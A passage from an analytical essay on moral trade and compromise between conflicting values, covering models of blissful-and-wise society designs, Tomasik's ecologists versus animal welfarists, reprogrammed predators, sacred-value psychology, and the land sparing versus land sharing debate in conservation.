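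Lewis also gives a geometric picture that makes the formula easier to remember. The two sets of scores are drawn as arrows, and the cosine of the angle between them is *r*. At 60 degrees *r* is 0.5, so a design four standard deviations above average on one view will on average be two above on the other. (The cosine is the correlation, not R-square as Lewis calls it, so at 60 degrees one score accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other, not half as he writes.) The compromise points halfway between the arrows, and √((1 + *r*)/2) is the cosine of half the angle. Unrelated views are at right angles, so the compromise is 45 degrees from each, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71.

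A fair comparison must also count what each side gets from the other's favourite design. On average, the most blissful design scores *rM* for wisdom. An equal division therefore gives each side (1 + *r*)/2 of its maximum, which is the square of the fraction it gets from the compromise. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so the compromise gives both sides more for every *r* between −1 and 1. The advantage shrinks as the views become more alike. Each side gets 0.71 of its maximum from the compromise and 0.5 from the division when *r* is 0, compared with 0.97 from the compromise and 0.95 from the division when *r* is 0.9.

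### When value is a product of factors

These results are encouraging because the model adds scores, so a society can make up for an average score in one respect with a high score in another. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* suggests that the value of the future may instead be the product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones could then be far from ideal because it lacks diversity. In one illustration, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

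Moorhouse and MacAskill note that individual wealth seems to follow a roughly *lognormal* distribution, which is what such multiplication would produce. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal. So if value is a product of factors, we can apply the same model to the logarithms of the scores.

Let *L* be the natural logarithm of how many times better the best design is than a typical one. On a logarithmic scale, each side's favourite is *L* above a typical design, and the best compromise is *L*√((1 + *r*)/2) above it. The yield is the ratio of their values, so we subtract the first height from the second and take the exponential:

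yield ≈ exp(−*L*(1 − √((1 + *r*)/2))).

If we assume for now that each side's favourite is worthless to the other, the compromise does as well as an equal division when this yield is one half. Solving for *r* gives *r* = 2(1 − 0.693/*L*)² − 1, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Best design compared with a typical one | *L* | Yield if *r* = 0 | Yield if *r* = 0.5 | Yield if *r* = 0.9 | Break-even *r* |
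|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times as good | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| 148 times as good | 5 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 22,000 times as good | 10 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Almost any two views can gain from sharing a design if the best design is only a few times better than a typical one, but they must already be closely aligned if it is thousands of times better. A longer search also raises the correlation needed to break even. If each standard deviation multiplies value by 2.7, the break-even correlation is about 0.24 when the groups search a thousand designs and 0.47 when they search a million. In the additive model, by contrast, the yield given by the formula did not depend on how good the best design was.

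If each view's value depends on ten equally important, independent factors, the correlation *r* is the fraction of those factors that the two views share, so sharing five gives an *r* of 0.5. To break even, hedonists and lovers of wisdom would need to share about half their factors when *L* is 5, and a little over seven in ten when *L* is 10.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a toy example that suggests a value for *L*. They value a future by multiplying five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future in the top thousandth is worth about 0.48, while the value of a typical one works out to about 0.009. The first is about 50 times better, so *L* is almost 4 and the break-even correlation is about 0.36. That figure is only a rough guide, because multiplying five factors that can't exceed 1 doesn't produce an exactly lognormal distribution.

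If we count what each side gets from the other's favourite, the break-even correlations rise to −0.47, 0.56 and 0.77. Even above those points the gains are small. The compromise never gives each side more than about 14 percent more than an equal division, whatever the values of *L* and *r*. It loses too much value when the views differ a lot, and the division already serves both sides well when they are close. The model therefore supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubt if value multiplies, but gives much more reason for hope if value adds up.

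One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* questions whether people should aim for the very best future. The series compares a near-best future to a small island that a ship must find. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably moves into better waters and perhaps settles somewhere very good that isn't the island. The reader doesn't discuss compromise, but in the model, groups that settle for a very good design have a lower *L*, so they can share that design even if their views are less alike.

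### What the model leaves out

The model assumes designs vary freely, with no fixed conflict between the two goods. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis 2016) points out that such conflicts often appear only at the extreme. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Similarly, Annie and Bob might agree about most societies because both prefer pious ones, yet find that each hour of worship goes to only one of their deities. A correlation measured across ordinary designs would then make a compromise look better than it is.

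Other omitted factors favour the compromise. Lewis credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with the point that a single option is more likely to be best by two measures if extreme scores are common. This could help the compromise if the extreme scores come from something both sides value. Suppose a rare discovery let minds run on a thousandth of the resources, but only a handful of designs could use it. One of those designs might well be the best for both bliss and wisdom.

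Achieving what one view values may also help achieve what the other values. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* (2026) gives the example of Arnold Schwarzenegger, who used his earnings from bodybuilding to buy property in Santa Monica. The money and reputation he gained in one field made the next easier to enter. Wise beings might discover new sources of bliss, but intense bliss might also leave them with little reason to study anything. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer could matter more than the correlation between bliss and wisdom that the designers start with.

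The groups can also do better than simply dividing resources, even if they don't agree on one design. Each could use its half for its favourite design, altered slightly to please the other group. A small change to a group's favourite design barely lowers its value to that group, because value changes slowly near a maximum. With *L* at 5 and *r* at 0.5, such concessions raise the value for each group from about 0.54 to 0.55, while the even-handed compromise would give each only 0.51.

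### Being suspicious of a perfect compromise

Lewis's second essay begins with Oliver arguing that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, and Oliver says the opera is best for that too. Lewis thinks Eleanor should suspect that Oliver was enthusiastic about the opera before he had reasons to support it. Oliver could still be right, so she should usually keep listening.

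The same caution applies to the claim that a society would be the best possible for both bliss and wisdom. It is easier to believe that a society would reach 80 percent of the best possible level of each, and that would be enough. Lewis draws a similar contrast between saying that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste, and saying that it is best for animals, generally good for health and the environment, and worse for taste. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* replies that it wouldn't be surprising if people who focus on the far future and people who don't ended up favouring the same actions. It doesn't argue that they do, and someone designing such a society would need that stronger claim.

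Lewis is nevertheless hopeful about moral trade, because the best option for one cause is likely to be "pretty good" for another. How encouraging this is depends on what that option is compared with. With *L* at 10 and *r* at 0.5, the hedonists' favourite society is typically 148 times better than an ordinary one for someone who values wisdom, but less than 1 percent as good as the best society that person could have.

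### Joy in knowledge

So far, the two groups have valued separate features of the same society. Some philosophers think joy and knowledge are worth more together than apart. *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019) discusses several versions. Derek Parfit suggested that pleasure and knowledge might each have little or no value alone, and that the good lies in having knowledge while strongly wanting it. Susan Wolf finds meaning in active engagement with worthwhile projects, and Shelly Kagan explores the view that wellbeing consists in enjoying things that are objectively good. All three views rely on G. E. Moore's principle of *organic unities*, that a whole can be worth more than its parts would be separately.

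For someone with such a view, the blissful and wise society could be the ideal rather than a compromise. Suppose bliss alone and wisdom alone are each worth 1, and joy in wisdom is worth 4. With the original energy requirements, 16 units of energy produce a value of 4 in one combined mind but only 1.6 in separate minds. A strict hedonist's yield is still 0.625, because she sees no extra value in the combination.

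The joy also has to be about the right thing. Hurka points out that a person who reads poetry while enjoying chocolate doesn't have the combined good, because her pleasure isn't in the poetry. A society that gave its scholars a bliss-inducing drug would satisfy hedonists but not Parfit. To satisfy him, they would have to enjoy understanding things, which may not be the most intense pleasure a mind can have.

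Hurka doubts that combining pleasure with achievement or knowledge adds value beyond that of the parts. He imagines that Picasso painted, and Tiger Woods played golf, only for the money, while enjoying other parts of their lives. Their achievements would still make their lives considerably better than earning the same money by counting blades of grass. Aristotle's pleasure in his physics also seems good to Hurka, even though much of the physics was false, because it is fitting to take pleasure in what one believes to be knowledge. If each part is valuable alone, a person who has only one may be worse off simply because they lack the other.

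He supports this with a case involving two people. If you are pleased that someone else is happy, her happiness is good and so is your pleasure. He doubts that your being right about her happiness adds a third good. He accepts that a person's own joy and knowledge might be different and doesn't claim to have refuted the theories. His argument depends on intuitions that others may not share, but it weakens the examples that made the combination look special.

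If Hurka is right that the values simply add up, someone who cares about both joy and knowledge has less reason to insist on a single society that has both. Blissful minds in one galaxy and wise minds in another might serve her nearly as well, unless putting both goods in the same minds saves resources. She would still have some reason to want the joy to be joy in understanding, because Hurka counts a fitting attitude as a separate good. But minds that delighted in false theories, as Aristotle did, could supply that good too, so anyone who wanted wisdom would still have to spend resources on the knowledge itself.

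## Wild nature preserved with less suffering

Planners of a new society can leave out anything that either side dislikes, but wild nature already exists and contains suffering. Tomasik's deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems as they are, including that suffering. His animal welfarists want to reduce it drastically, even if most wildlife habitats disappear. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach, and each side expects 50 out of 100 from the race.

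As a compromise, the welfarists might offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the large animals don't depend on. They would keep some animals of every kind, and supply lifelike robot animals and simulations of wildlife without the suffering. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as victory, so both sides would be certain to get about 60 percent of what victory would give them.

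On a graph with the welfarists' value along the bottom and the ecologists' value up the side, fights at different odds form a straight line between the two outright victories. Tomasik's frontier joins the same two points but bulges above the line. For illustration, he sets the ecologists' value at 100 − *W*²/100, where *W* is the welfarists' value. Raising the welfarists' value from 0 to 10 then lowers the ecologists' value by only 1, while raising it from 90 to 100 lowers the ecologists' value by 19. The two sides do equally well at about 62 each, close to the 60 in the story.

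### Where the extra ten points come from

A compromise could be better than a fight because neither side risks losing everything, because each side gives up what it values least, or because one object, such as a robot deer, serves both sides. Only the last of these is joint production, and Tomasik's figure of 60 doesn't separate it from the other two.

If both views are linear, avoiding the risk again has no value by itself. The ecologists could keep half of every habitat and the welfarists could clear the other half, but each side would get the same 50 it expected from the fight.

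Choosing what to give up can achieve much more. Suppose we rank wild animals by how much the ecologists value them per unit of suffering, with termites at the bottom and elephants at the top, and this value rises steadily from zero to twice the average. If the welfarists start at the bottom and remove a fraction *x* of all the suffering, the ecologists lose *x*² of what they value. This is exactly Tomasik's curve, but it requires no robots. Removing half of the suffering would leave the ecologists with 75, and continuing until both sides did equally well would give each of them 62. So careful selection could account for the whole gain.

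Now suppose a robot replaces every animal the welfarists remove. The ecologists value each robot half as much as the animal it replaced, and the robot suffers a tenth as much. Both sides can then reach about 70. Tomasik expects robot animals to suffer somewhat, though less than real ones, because they would have no predators or competitors and could manage with simpler minds.

| Arrangement | Value to ecologists | Value to welfarists |
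|---|---|---|
| Fight with even odds | 50 | 50 |
| Each side takes half of every habitat | 50 | 50 |
| Welfarists remove half of the suffering, least valued animals first | 75 | 50 |
| Welfarists remove 62 percent of it, least valued animals first | 62 | 62 |
| Welfarists remove 78 percent, and a robot replaces each animal | 70 | 70 |

On these assumptions, choosing which animals to remove adds 12 points for each side and the robots add 8. The robots' contribution depends entirely on the invented figure of one half, so it illustrates the method and isn't an estimate.

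The ecologists might also care more about the variety of species than about the number of animals, as Tomasik suggests. If a tenth of every habitat gave them 90 percent of what they wanted, the welfarists could have the rest, and each side would get 90 percent without sharing anything. The ecologists would then resemble the majority who were content with the Milky Way, and robots could add very little.

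### Whether a robot deer counts

Tomasik also imagines one faction that wants only paperclips, another that wants only staples, and a staple design with room for paperclips inside. Everyone would accept those as real paperclips, but many people would doubt that a robot deer was an acceptable deer.

In *Naturalness, Wild-Animal Suffering, and Palmer on Laissez-Faire* (2018), the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger offers one reason to doubt it. He considers something natural to the extent that humans have not influenced it. He asks us to imagine learning that the Old Faithful geyser in Yellowstone erupts on time because park staff put baking soda in its plumbing. The eruptions would look the same, but we would no longer admire them, because we had been admiring something that nobody planned. A robot deer is entirely a human product, so it has no value of this kind, however gracefully it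 moves.

Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is glad to know there are predators in his woods even if he never meets one, and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties". Some ecologists may simply enjoy watching the animals, and they could value a good robot nearly as much. If the ecologists give robots no value, both sides are back at 62. The welfarists would then prefer to have no robots, since even robots may suffer a little.

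Hettinger's view also gives a reason to doubt the 62. In one of the impoverished worlds he describes, humans have decided which species exist, where they live and how densely. Tomasik's compromise would require people to make those decisions for most of the planet. The surviving elephants would live in an ecosystem that people had altered. If that made each surviving animal worth a third less to the ecologists, the two sides would meet at 50 each, which is no better than a plain division of every habitat. An ecologist who shares Hettinger's view therefore has reason to prefer dividing by region, which leaves some ecosystems entirely unmanaged.

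Naturalness can return, however. Hettinger compares human influence to boot prints in spring snow, and notes that old mining roads in the Rocky Mountains are often hard to find after nature has taken them over. He also judges an intervention by its effect on total human influence, intended or not. The philosopher Clare Palmer worries that altering the genes of pikas, small mountain mammals, to help them survive a warmer climate would spread human intention across the landscape. Hettinger replies that letting climate change wipe out the pikas of the American West might be an even greater human impact. So he might accept some interventions to help animals, particularly if they undid earlier damage or needed no permanent staff.

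### When one side's good is the other's evil

Tomasik's scale sets defeat at 0 for both sides, which hides how much the welfarists dislike wild nature. Suppose they value land full of contented animals at 1, empty land at 0 and wilderness at −1. The ecologists value wilderness at 1 and the other two at 0. If they divide the land equally, the ecologists get 0.5. The welfarists get 0, because the suffering on the ecologists' half cancels out the happiness on their own.

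A milder wilderness could have the usual species but far fewer parasites. Suppose the ecologists value it at 0.6 and the welfarists at −0.1, slightly worse than empty land. These yields add up to only 0.5. Yet if the parties give seven eighths of the land to the milder wilderness and one eighth to contented animals, the ecologists get about 0.53 and the welfarists about 0.04, so both do better than under the equal division. The welfarists have reason to help create something they consider bad because it replaces something they consider much worse.

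The earlier test measures each side's yield on a scale from the other side's favourite use to its own. For the welfarists, −0.1 is 45 percent of the way from −1 to 1. For the ecologists, 0.6 is 60 percent of the way from 0 to 1. These add up to 1.05, which is just enough to pass.

No design could pass this test if the ecologists valued suffering itself exactly as much as the welfarists hated it and neither side cared about anything else, because every gain for one would be an equal loss for the other. Tomasik expects a bulging frontier only when the values are not complete opposites. He quotes Hettinger's statement that respect for nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support", which may sound like an endorsement of the pain.

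Hettinger (2010), in *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation*, counts the suffering and death that predators cause as important disvalues, though he also finds a tragic beauty in predation. Raterman, another environmental philosopher, argues that environmentalists can lament predation without being committed to preventing it. On the welfarist side, Everett argues in *Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation* that welfarists need not protect prey from predators. People with these views disagree much less than Tomasik's two factions do, so they have less to gain from a clever design.

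How bad wilderness is by the welfarists' values depends partly on what wild animals' lives are like. In his book *Wild Animal Ethics*, Kyle Johannsen claims that most wild animals lead miserable lives. *The Value of Wild Nature* (2021) replies that he would need far more evidence to show this. If most of those lives are good, the welfarists would want to keep much of the wilderness for the animals' sake. They might still want to treat the worst diseases, but they would no longer have a reason to clear habitats.

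### Lions that don't hunt

Some welfarists would rather change the animals than replace them. David Pearce considers two ways to end predation in *Reprogramming Predators* (BLTC, 2009, last updated 2015). The first is to give carnivores long-acting contraceptives and let them die out. Managers would then use contraceptives more selectively on zebra, buffalo and other prey to keep them from overrunning the parks.

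The second option is to keep the lions but change their behaviour. Researchers have already steered rats by stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains, and Pearce thinks similar implants, with cameras and satellite tracking, could reward lions for leaving other animals alone. Genetic changes might do the same, and the lions could eat lab-grown meat. His natural precedent is Kamunyak, a lioness in Kenya who adopted baby oryxes at least six times between 2002 and 2004 and protected them from other predators. Engineers might also remove prey animals' fear, since a common parasite already makes infected rodents seek out places that smell of cats.

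A reprogrammed lion comes closer to a hybrid good than a robot does. It is alive, it looks like a lion, and the zebras are safe. Critics object that an animal that doesn't hunt is no longer a true lion. Pearce asks in response whether it is wrong to change a creature's nature if that nature causes terrible suffering. He points out that a cure for human serial killers would also take away their former identity, and we would probably still want to use it. He adds that resources are limited, so keeping lions as they are means doing without other animals that could have lived instead.

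These arguments are about what the ecologists ought to value. If the ecologists are persuaded, they will give up part of their claim and there will be less to negotiate. Otherwise, the reprogrammed lion is worth no more to them than before. An ecologist can also accept that lions take resources from other animals and still prefer the lions.

Hettinger cites Pearce's plan for a "pan-species welfare state" as an example of what he opposes. He thinks humans should not be responsible for everything, and that a species with proper humility would share the Earth and stop trying to manage it. He also appeals to ordinary judgements. People prefer finding wild mushrooms to picking them out of a supermarket bin, admire an athlete less after learning that the athlete used steroids, and judge a death caused by a predator differently from a murder. He says anyone who denies that naturalness has value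 must treat all these judgements as delusions.

The examples make it plausible that many people value naturalness, but they don't establish how much it is worth when preserving it means letting a zebra slowly suffocate. Hettinger doesn't claim that naturalness always outweighs other values. He thinks a natural earthquake is less bad than an identical one caused by fracking, but still bad. His disagreement with Pearce is therefore partly about how much weight naturalness deserves, and two people who weigh the same things differently can usually find something to trade.

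Wildlife managers already use a modest version of Pearce's first method. He reports that Kruger National Park in South Africa has used contraception on elephants instead of culling, which kills whole families. The example is evidence that the method is practical, but weaker evidence that it does much good, because he gives no figures for births prevented or effects on the treated animals.

How well contraception serves both sides depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a cull, people control the herd either way, so the ecologists lose little and the welfarists avoid the killing. If the alternative is to bring back predators, the sides may disagree. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum prefers sterilising prey to restoring their predators. Hettinger grants that this seems best for limiting suffering, but says environmentalists would object to so much interference.

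He also suggests that predators may spare some animals a slower death from hunger, cold or disease. The welfarists would have to weigh this against the fear and stress that predators cause in the whole herd. If the quicker deaths mattered more, bringing back predators would give the ecologists a wilder landscape and the welfarists less suffering, without requiring any new inventions.

### Refusing to name a price

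All these calculations assume that each side is willing to say how much wilderness it would give up for how much relief from suffering, but people often refuse to make such comparisons. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a value sacred if a moral community treats it as infinitely important, so that no one may weigh it against ordinary goods, though they add that people's actual choices may not live up to this. An ecologist who held wilderness sacred would reject the claim that a compromise was "60 percent as good" before hearing the details.

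In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and classified 90 as consistent libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine that most Americans consider off limits, including votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. On a moral outrage index built from seven-point scales, the forbidden purchases averaged 4.48 and the ordinary ones 2.68, though the libertarians expressed little outrage at either.

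Just thinking about such purchases also seemed to make people want to reaffirm their values. Liberals and conservatives asked after reading the list were keener to volunteer for a campaign against the sale of adoption rights (averaging about 5.6 out of 7) than those asked before reading it (about 4.4).

The second experiment is more relevant to negotiators. Tetlock and colleagues told 228 people about a hospital manager deciding whether to give a five-year-old boy a liver transplant. In one version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In another, there was only one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old boy needed it too. When the manager weighed the boy's life against money, participants were more outraged if he found the decision difficult and took a long time over it (4.48) than if he found it easy and decided quickly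 (3.23). When he had to choose between the two boys, they were less outraged by a long, difficult decision (3.18) than by a quick, easy one (4.37).

This fits Tomasik's suggestion that people will give up something sacred more readily for something else sacred than for money. The welfarists might therefore be more likely to reach an agreement if they offered permanent protection for one forest in return for changes to another, rather than payment for each species they remove. A long negotiation over the price of each species could offend the ecologists even if the final terms were generous.

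The experiments support this advice only indirectly. The participants judged someone else's decision rather than bargaining themselves, and none of the choices concerned wild nature. The way people describe a trade may also matter as much as its terms. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one if it is presented as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. The ecologists may accept fewer insects as a sad necessity for sparing animals pain, but refuse the same terms if the welfarists call them a good deal.

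## Farmland and forests that must yield both produce and wildlife

Ecologists can measure joint production on farmland by counting the wild animals and weighing the harvest. A region may have to feed its people, many of whom also want its wild species to survive. Under *land sharing*, farmers produce food and wildlife in the same fields, using fewer chemicals and keeping features such as trees and hedges. Under *land sparing*, they farm part of the land intensively and leave the rest wild. The names can be confusing, but land sharing is the hybrid good, since the same land yields both food and wildlife, while land sparing splits them between separate areas.

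Wildlife-friendly methods usually reduce the harvest. Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss* that this is why farmers rarely adopt them without a subsidy or a higher price. The smaller harvest also means that a region using these methods needs more farmland to produce the same food. Intensive farming can leave more land wild, but fewer wild species can live in the fields.

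### How the shape of a curve decides the matter

Green, Cornell and colleagues (2005), in *Farming and the fate of wild nature*, proposed a model for weighing these effects. It starts with a graph for each species. The horizontal axis shows farm yield, the food produced per hectare, from 0 on wild land to 1 for the most a hectare can sustain. The vertical axis shows how densely the species lives on such land, and here its density in wild habitat counts as 1. (On a view that values only food, a field's farm yield is also its yield in the sense used so far.)

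Suppose the region must produce a fixed amount of food, equal to half its maximum. If it shares, it farms all its land at a farm yield of 0.5. If it spares, it farms half the land at a farm yield of 1 and leaves the other half wild. Both plans produce the same amount of food, so a species is better off under whichever gives it the larger total population.

The answer can differ between species. In an invented example, a sensitive forest bird has density (1 − *y*)³ at farm yield *y*, and a more tolerant bird has density 1 − *y*².

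| Farm yield | Density of forest bird | Density of tolerant bird |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wild) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under sharing, the region has 12.5 percent as many forest birds and 75 percent as many tolerant birds as it would if it were all wild. Under sparing, it has 50 percent as many of each, all in the wild half. Sparing therefore supports four times as many forest birds as sharing, but a third fewer tolerant birds.

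A straight line on the graph from wild land to the most intensive farmland gives the population under sparing for every food target. The forest bird's curve lies below this line because even light farming drives most of the birds away. The tolerant bird's curve lies above it because light farming does little harm. Comparing a curve with the line is the same test as *a* + *b* > 1. The gently farmed fields score 0.5 for food and 0.125 for the forest bird, a total of 0.625, but 0.5 and 0.75 for the tolerant bird, a total of 1.25. If some birds survived even in the most intensive fields, the line would end higher, and sharing would have to support more birds to do better than sparing.

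Intermediate plans are also possible. The best farm yield for a species is the one that reduces its population least per unit of food produced. Suppose a third bird has a density of 0.9 on farmland with any yield up to 0.6, and 0.1 on the most intensive farmland. If the region farmed five sixths of its land at a yield of 0.6 and left a sixth wild, this bird would have 92 percent of its full population, compared with 90 percent under sharing and 55 percent under sparing.

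The amount of food required also matters. If the region must produce 80 percent of its maximum, the forest bird falls to less than 1 percent of its full population under sharing but keeps 20 percent under sparing.

### What ecologists found in the field

In 2011, Phalan and colleagues published a test of the model in the Upper Guinea forests of Ghana and the Upper Gangetic Plain of India. They surveyed birds and trees over one to two years, at sites ranging from natural habitat to high-yield farmland. According to Kremen's *Reframing the land-sparing/land-sharing debate for biodiversity conservation* (2015), they then fitted a density curve for each species and separated the species that farming harms from those it benefits. For a range of food targets, they calculated each species' total population under each plan and counted how many species did best under each.

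Most bird species and most tree species did best under sparing in both countries. The result was strongest for species with small global ranges, which are often at greatest risk. However, Phalan and colleagues warned that their results could not show sparing to be best everywhere and for all kinds of wildlife, according to Mongabay's *Controversial study finds intensive farming partnered with strict protected areas is best* (2011).

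Researchers later found the same pattern in Uganda, Colombia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Brazil and Uruguay. Phalan (2018) reviews this work in *What Have We Learned from the Land Sparing-sharing Model?* and gives the chocolate-backed kingfisher as a typical case. Even the most complex agroforests, where crops grow among trees, are a poor substitute for its native forest. By 2025, Balmford and colleagues had compared results for 1,766 species at current levels of food production. Most had curves that sagged, like the invented forest bird's.

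Phalan thinks this pattern is so consistent because most species are fairly rare and specialised, and clearing the undergrowth to plant coffee or cocoa may remove something they need. A bird that needs nest holes, insects and deep shade can't make up for lost nest holes with extra insects, so its density is more like a product of factors than a sum. Products were also much less favourable to compromise than sums in the search for a blissful and wise society.

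Some field studies do favour sharing, but Balmford and colleagues argue that each lacks something essential. Some record which species are present but not how many individuals there are. Phalan notes that a species could lose 99 percent of its population at a site and still count as present. Other studies include no wild or high-yield sites, or compare plans that produce different amounts of food.

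A single study can even support opposite conclusions, depending on the measure used. On cacao farms in Indonesia, Steffan-Dewenter and colleagues found about as many species in agroforestry plots as in nearly natural forest, and concluded in favour of sharing. But only about 40 percent of the forest-dependent species lived in the plots, and later reviewers cited the study in support of sparing. The plots might be an excellent way to combine farming and wildlife for someone who wants a countryside full of living things, but they are a much worse one for someone who wants the forest's own species to survive.

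Phalan traces part of the dispute to this difference in values. The model assumes that wild species matter for their own sake and is meant to find how people can feed themselves with the least harm to those species. Supporters of sharing, he says, tend to ask how a landscape can meet many human needs, with wildlife as one part of the answer.

### Plans with three kinds of land

In Europe, many wild species depend on traditional, low-intensity farming, and neither wilderness nor intensive fields suit them. Balmford and colleagues report that overall results there improve slightly if planners add a third kind of land, farmed at low yields for these species. The remaining farmland then has to produce more.

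Suppose a meadow bird lives only on land with a farm yield of 0.2, and the region again needs half of its maximum output. It could manage 25 percent of its land for the meadow bird, farm 45 percent as intensively as possible, and leave 30 percent wild. This produces enough food, since 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.5. The meadow bird population rises from zero to 25 percent of its maximum, while the forest bird population falls from 50 percent to about 43 percent. Because meadow birds have their own share of the land, no single field has to serve every purpose.

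Loos and von Wehrden (*Beyond Biodiversity Conservation*, 2018) defend land sharing in Europe's cultural landscapes partly because people live and work there, and call these landscapes a successful but fragile example of it. The three-part plan meets some of this concern, but preserving a landscape's farming traditions may take more land than conserving its birds. Phalan would also protect such places for their ecological and cultural value, but he doubts that they are a model for feeding people, because lightly grazed grasslands produce very little food.

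*Using the natural capital framework to integrate biodiversity* argues that less damaging diets in rich countries would lower the amount of food required and help wildlife under any plan, but that sparing would still do better than sharing. Sparing may also cost less. In an experiment on which schemes subsidised British farmers would accept, the farmers wanted higher payments for sparing than for sharing. But Balmford and colleagues report that sparing does so much more for wildlife and carbon storage that it could meet the same targets at about half the public cost.

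### Whether spared land stays wild

The model compares ways of using land but doesn't predict what people will do. Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist who led the Green Revolution, believed that higher farm yields would leave more land for other uses, including wildlife. Phalan reports that the new crops saved roughly 20 million hectares, only 2 million of them forest, which is far less than the 560 million Borlaug predicted. People mostly used the higher yields to produce more and cheaper food.

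Higher yields can make farming more profitable or food cheaper, so farmers cultivate some of the land they could have spared. Economists call this a *rebound*. In the extreme case, known as the Jevons paradox, the farmed area grows. Balmford and colleagues find that most studies report a moderate rebound and that the extreme case is rare.

Balmford, Green and colleagues (2018) asked in *How imperfect can land sparing be before land sharing is more favourable* how much rebound, the ploughing of land freed by intensive farming, sparing could withstand. With the data from Ghana and India, sparing remained better unless the rebound was more than about 70 percent. The forest bird example gives a similar figure. If intensive farming frees half the region but farmers then plough three quarters of that half, the bird keeps 12.5 percent of its full population, the same as under sharing. The region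 also produces 87.5 percent of its maximum output instead of 50, so most of the gain intended for wildlife has gone to the people who wanted food.

Governments and charities can reduce the rebound by linking higher yields to protection. In Benin, formal land rights encouraged smallholders to invest in their fields and reduced deforestation by a fifth. In the eastern Amazon, technical support doubled smallholders' incomes while forest clearance fell by 80 percent. The choice of crop also seems to matter. Farmers in Malawi cleared forest more slowly when they received help to grow more maize, but not when the help was for tobacco.

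Protecting land by law may not be enough. The ecologist William Laurance told Mongabay that many tropical reserves suffer encroachment, so the choice between land sparing and land sharing may depend on the place, although he expected sparing to be generally better where feasible. Shared land is not secure either. Phalan notes that low-yield farms often lose money even with subsidies, and their owners tend to abandon them or farm them more intensively.

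Sharing can also move the damage elsewhere. Organic methods typically lower farm yields by at least 19 to 25 percent, so a country that adopts them widely will probably import more food. Balmford and colleagues cite an estimate that a tonne of food imported into the United Kingdom contributes about 2.1 times as much to extinctions as a tonne produced there. A study that counts only British birds would not measure this harm.

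### Isolated reserves, pollution and hunger

Kremen's main ecological objection is that field surveys are too short. Most last a single year, while species can take centuries to disappear from an isolated patch of forest. She cites estimates that a patch of more than 1,000 hectares takes over 300 years to lose half its species, and one of more than 10,000 hectares about 800 years. Some species that ecologists count in today's forests may already be dying out there, especially if intensive farmland stops them from moving between reserves.

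She would prefer large reserves surrounded by wildlife-friendly farms, but this might leave the forest bird with less habitat. If the farms yield 0.8 instead of 1, they need 62.5 percent of the land, and the reserve shrinks from 50 percent to 37.5. For the bird to do equally well, these farms would have to make each hectare of reserve about a third more valuable to it in the long run, by connecting its population with others. This may be possible over several centuries, but surveys lasting a year or two can't show whether it happens.

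Some wildlife-friendly practices cost the farmer nothing, so there is no dispute over them. In Indonesia, cacao growers can reduce shade to get a larger harvest and still support many birds if they keep the number and variety of trees. Oil palm growers gain nothing by stripping the ferns and other plants that grow on their palms, so they can leave these plants in place. Kremen thinks researchers should look for more practices like these instead of comparing two broad strategies. Phalan and Green both accept combining the two strategies wherever that doesn't reduce farm yields.

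The scale of a survey also matters, because gently farmed land varies from field to field and comparisons of small plots may miss much of the variety across a whole landscape. *Land Sparing Versus Land Sharing* (Fischer, Abson and colleagues, 2014) lists such scale effects among the unsettled problems. A Colombian study of birds and dung beetles addressed one aspect of scale by comparing land at different distances from large forests. Sparing was better at every distance, although sharing supported a similar number of species close to the forest. Kremen points out that nobody had surveyed the small patches of woodland within the pastures, an omission that may have made sharing look worse than it was.

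Pollution is harder to fit into the model, because a density curve shows what lives on a piece of land but not what its fertiliser and pesticides do downstream. *Land sparing or sharing* (2026) compares sparing and sharing in pairs of streams, using the small invertebrates found there. Freshwater ecosystems are losing species two to three times as fast as those on land, so a plan that suits forest birds could still be bad for a river.

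Balmford and colleagues reply that we should compare the harm per tonne of food, since less intensive farming needs more land to produce the same amount. On that basis, high-yield farms often do less damage than people expect. British dairy farms that use less land per litre of milk tend to lose less soil. But among 74 British pig farming systems, those that used less land tended to use more antimicrobial drugs. Some improvements both raise yields and reduce harm. In China, advice to 21 million smallholders raised grain yields by more than 10 percent over ten years, while the release of reactive nitrogen fell by about 16 percent.

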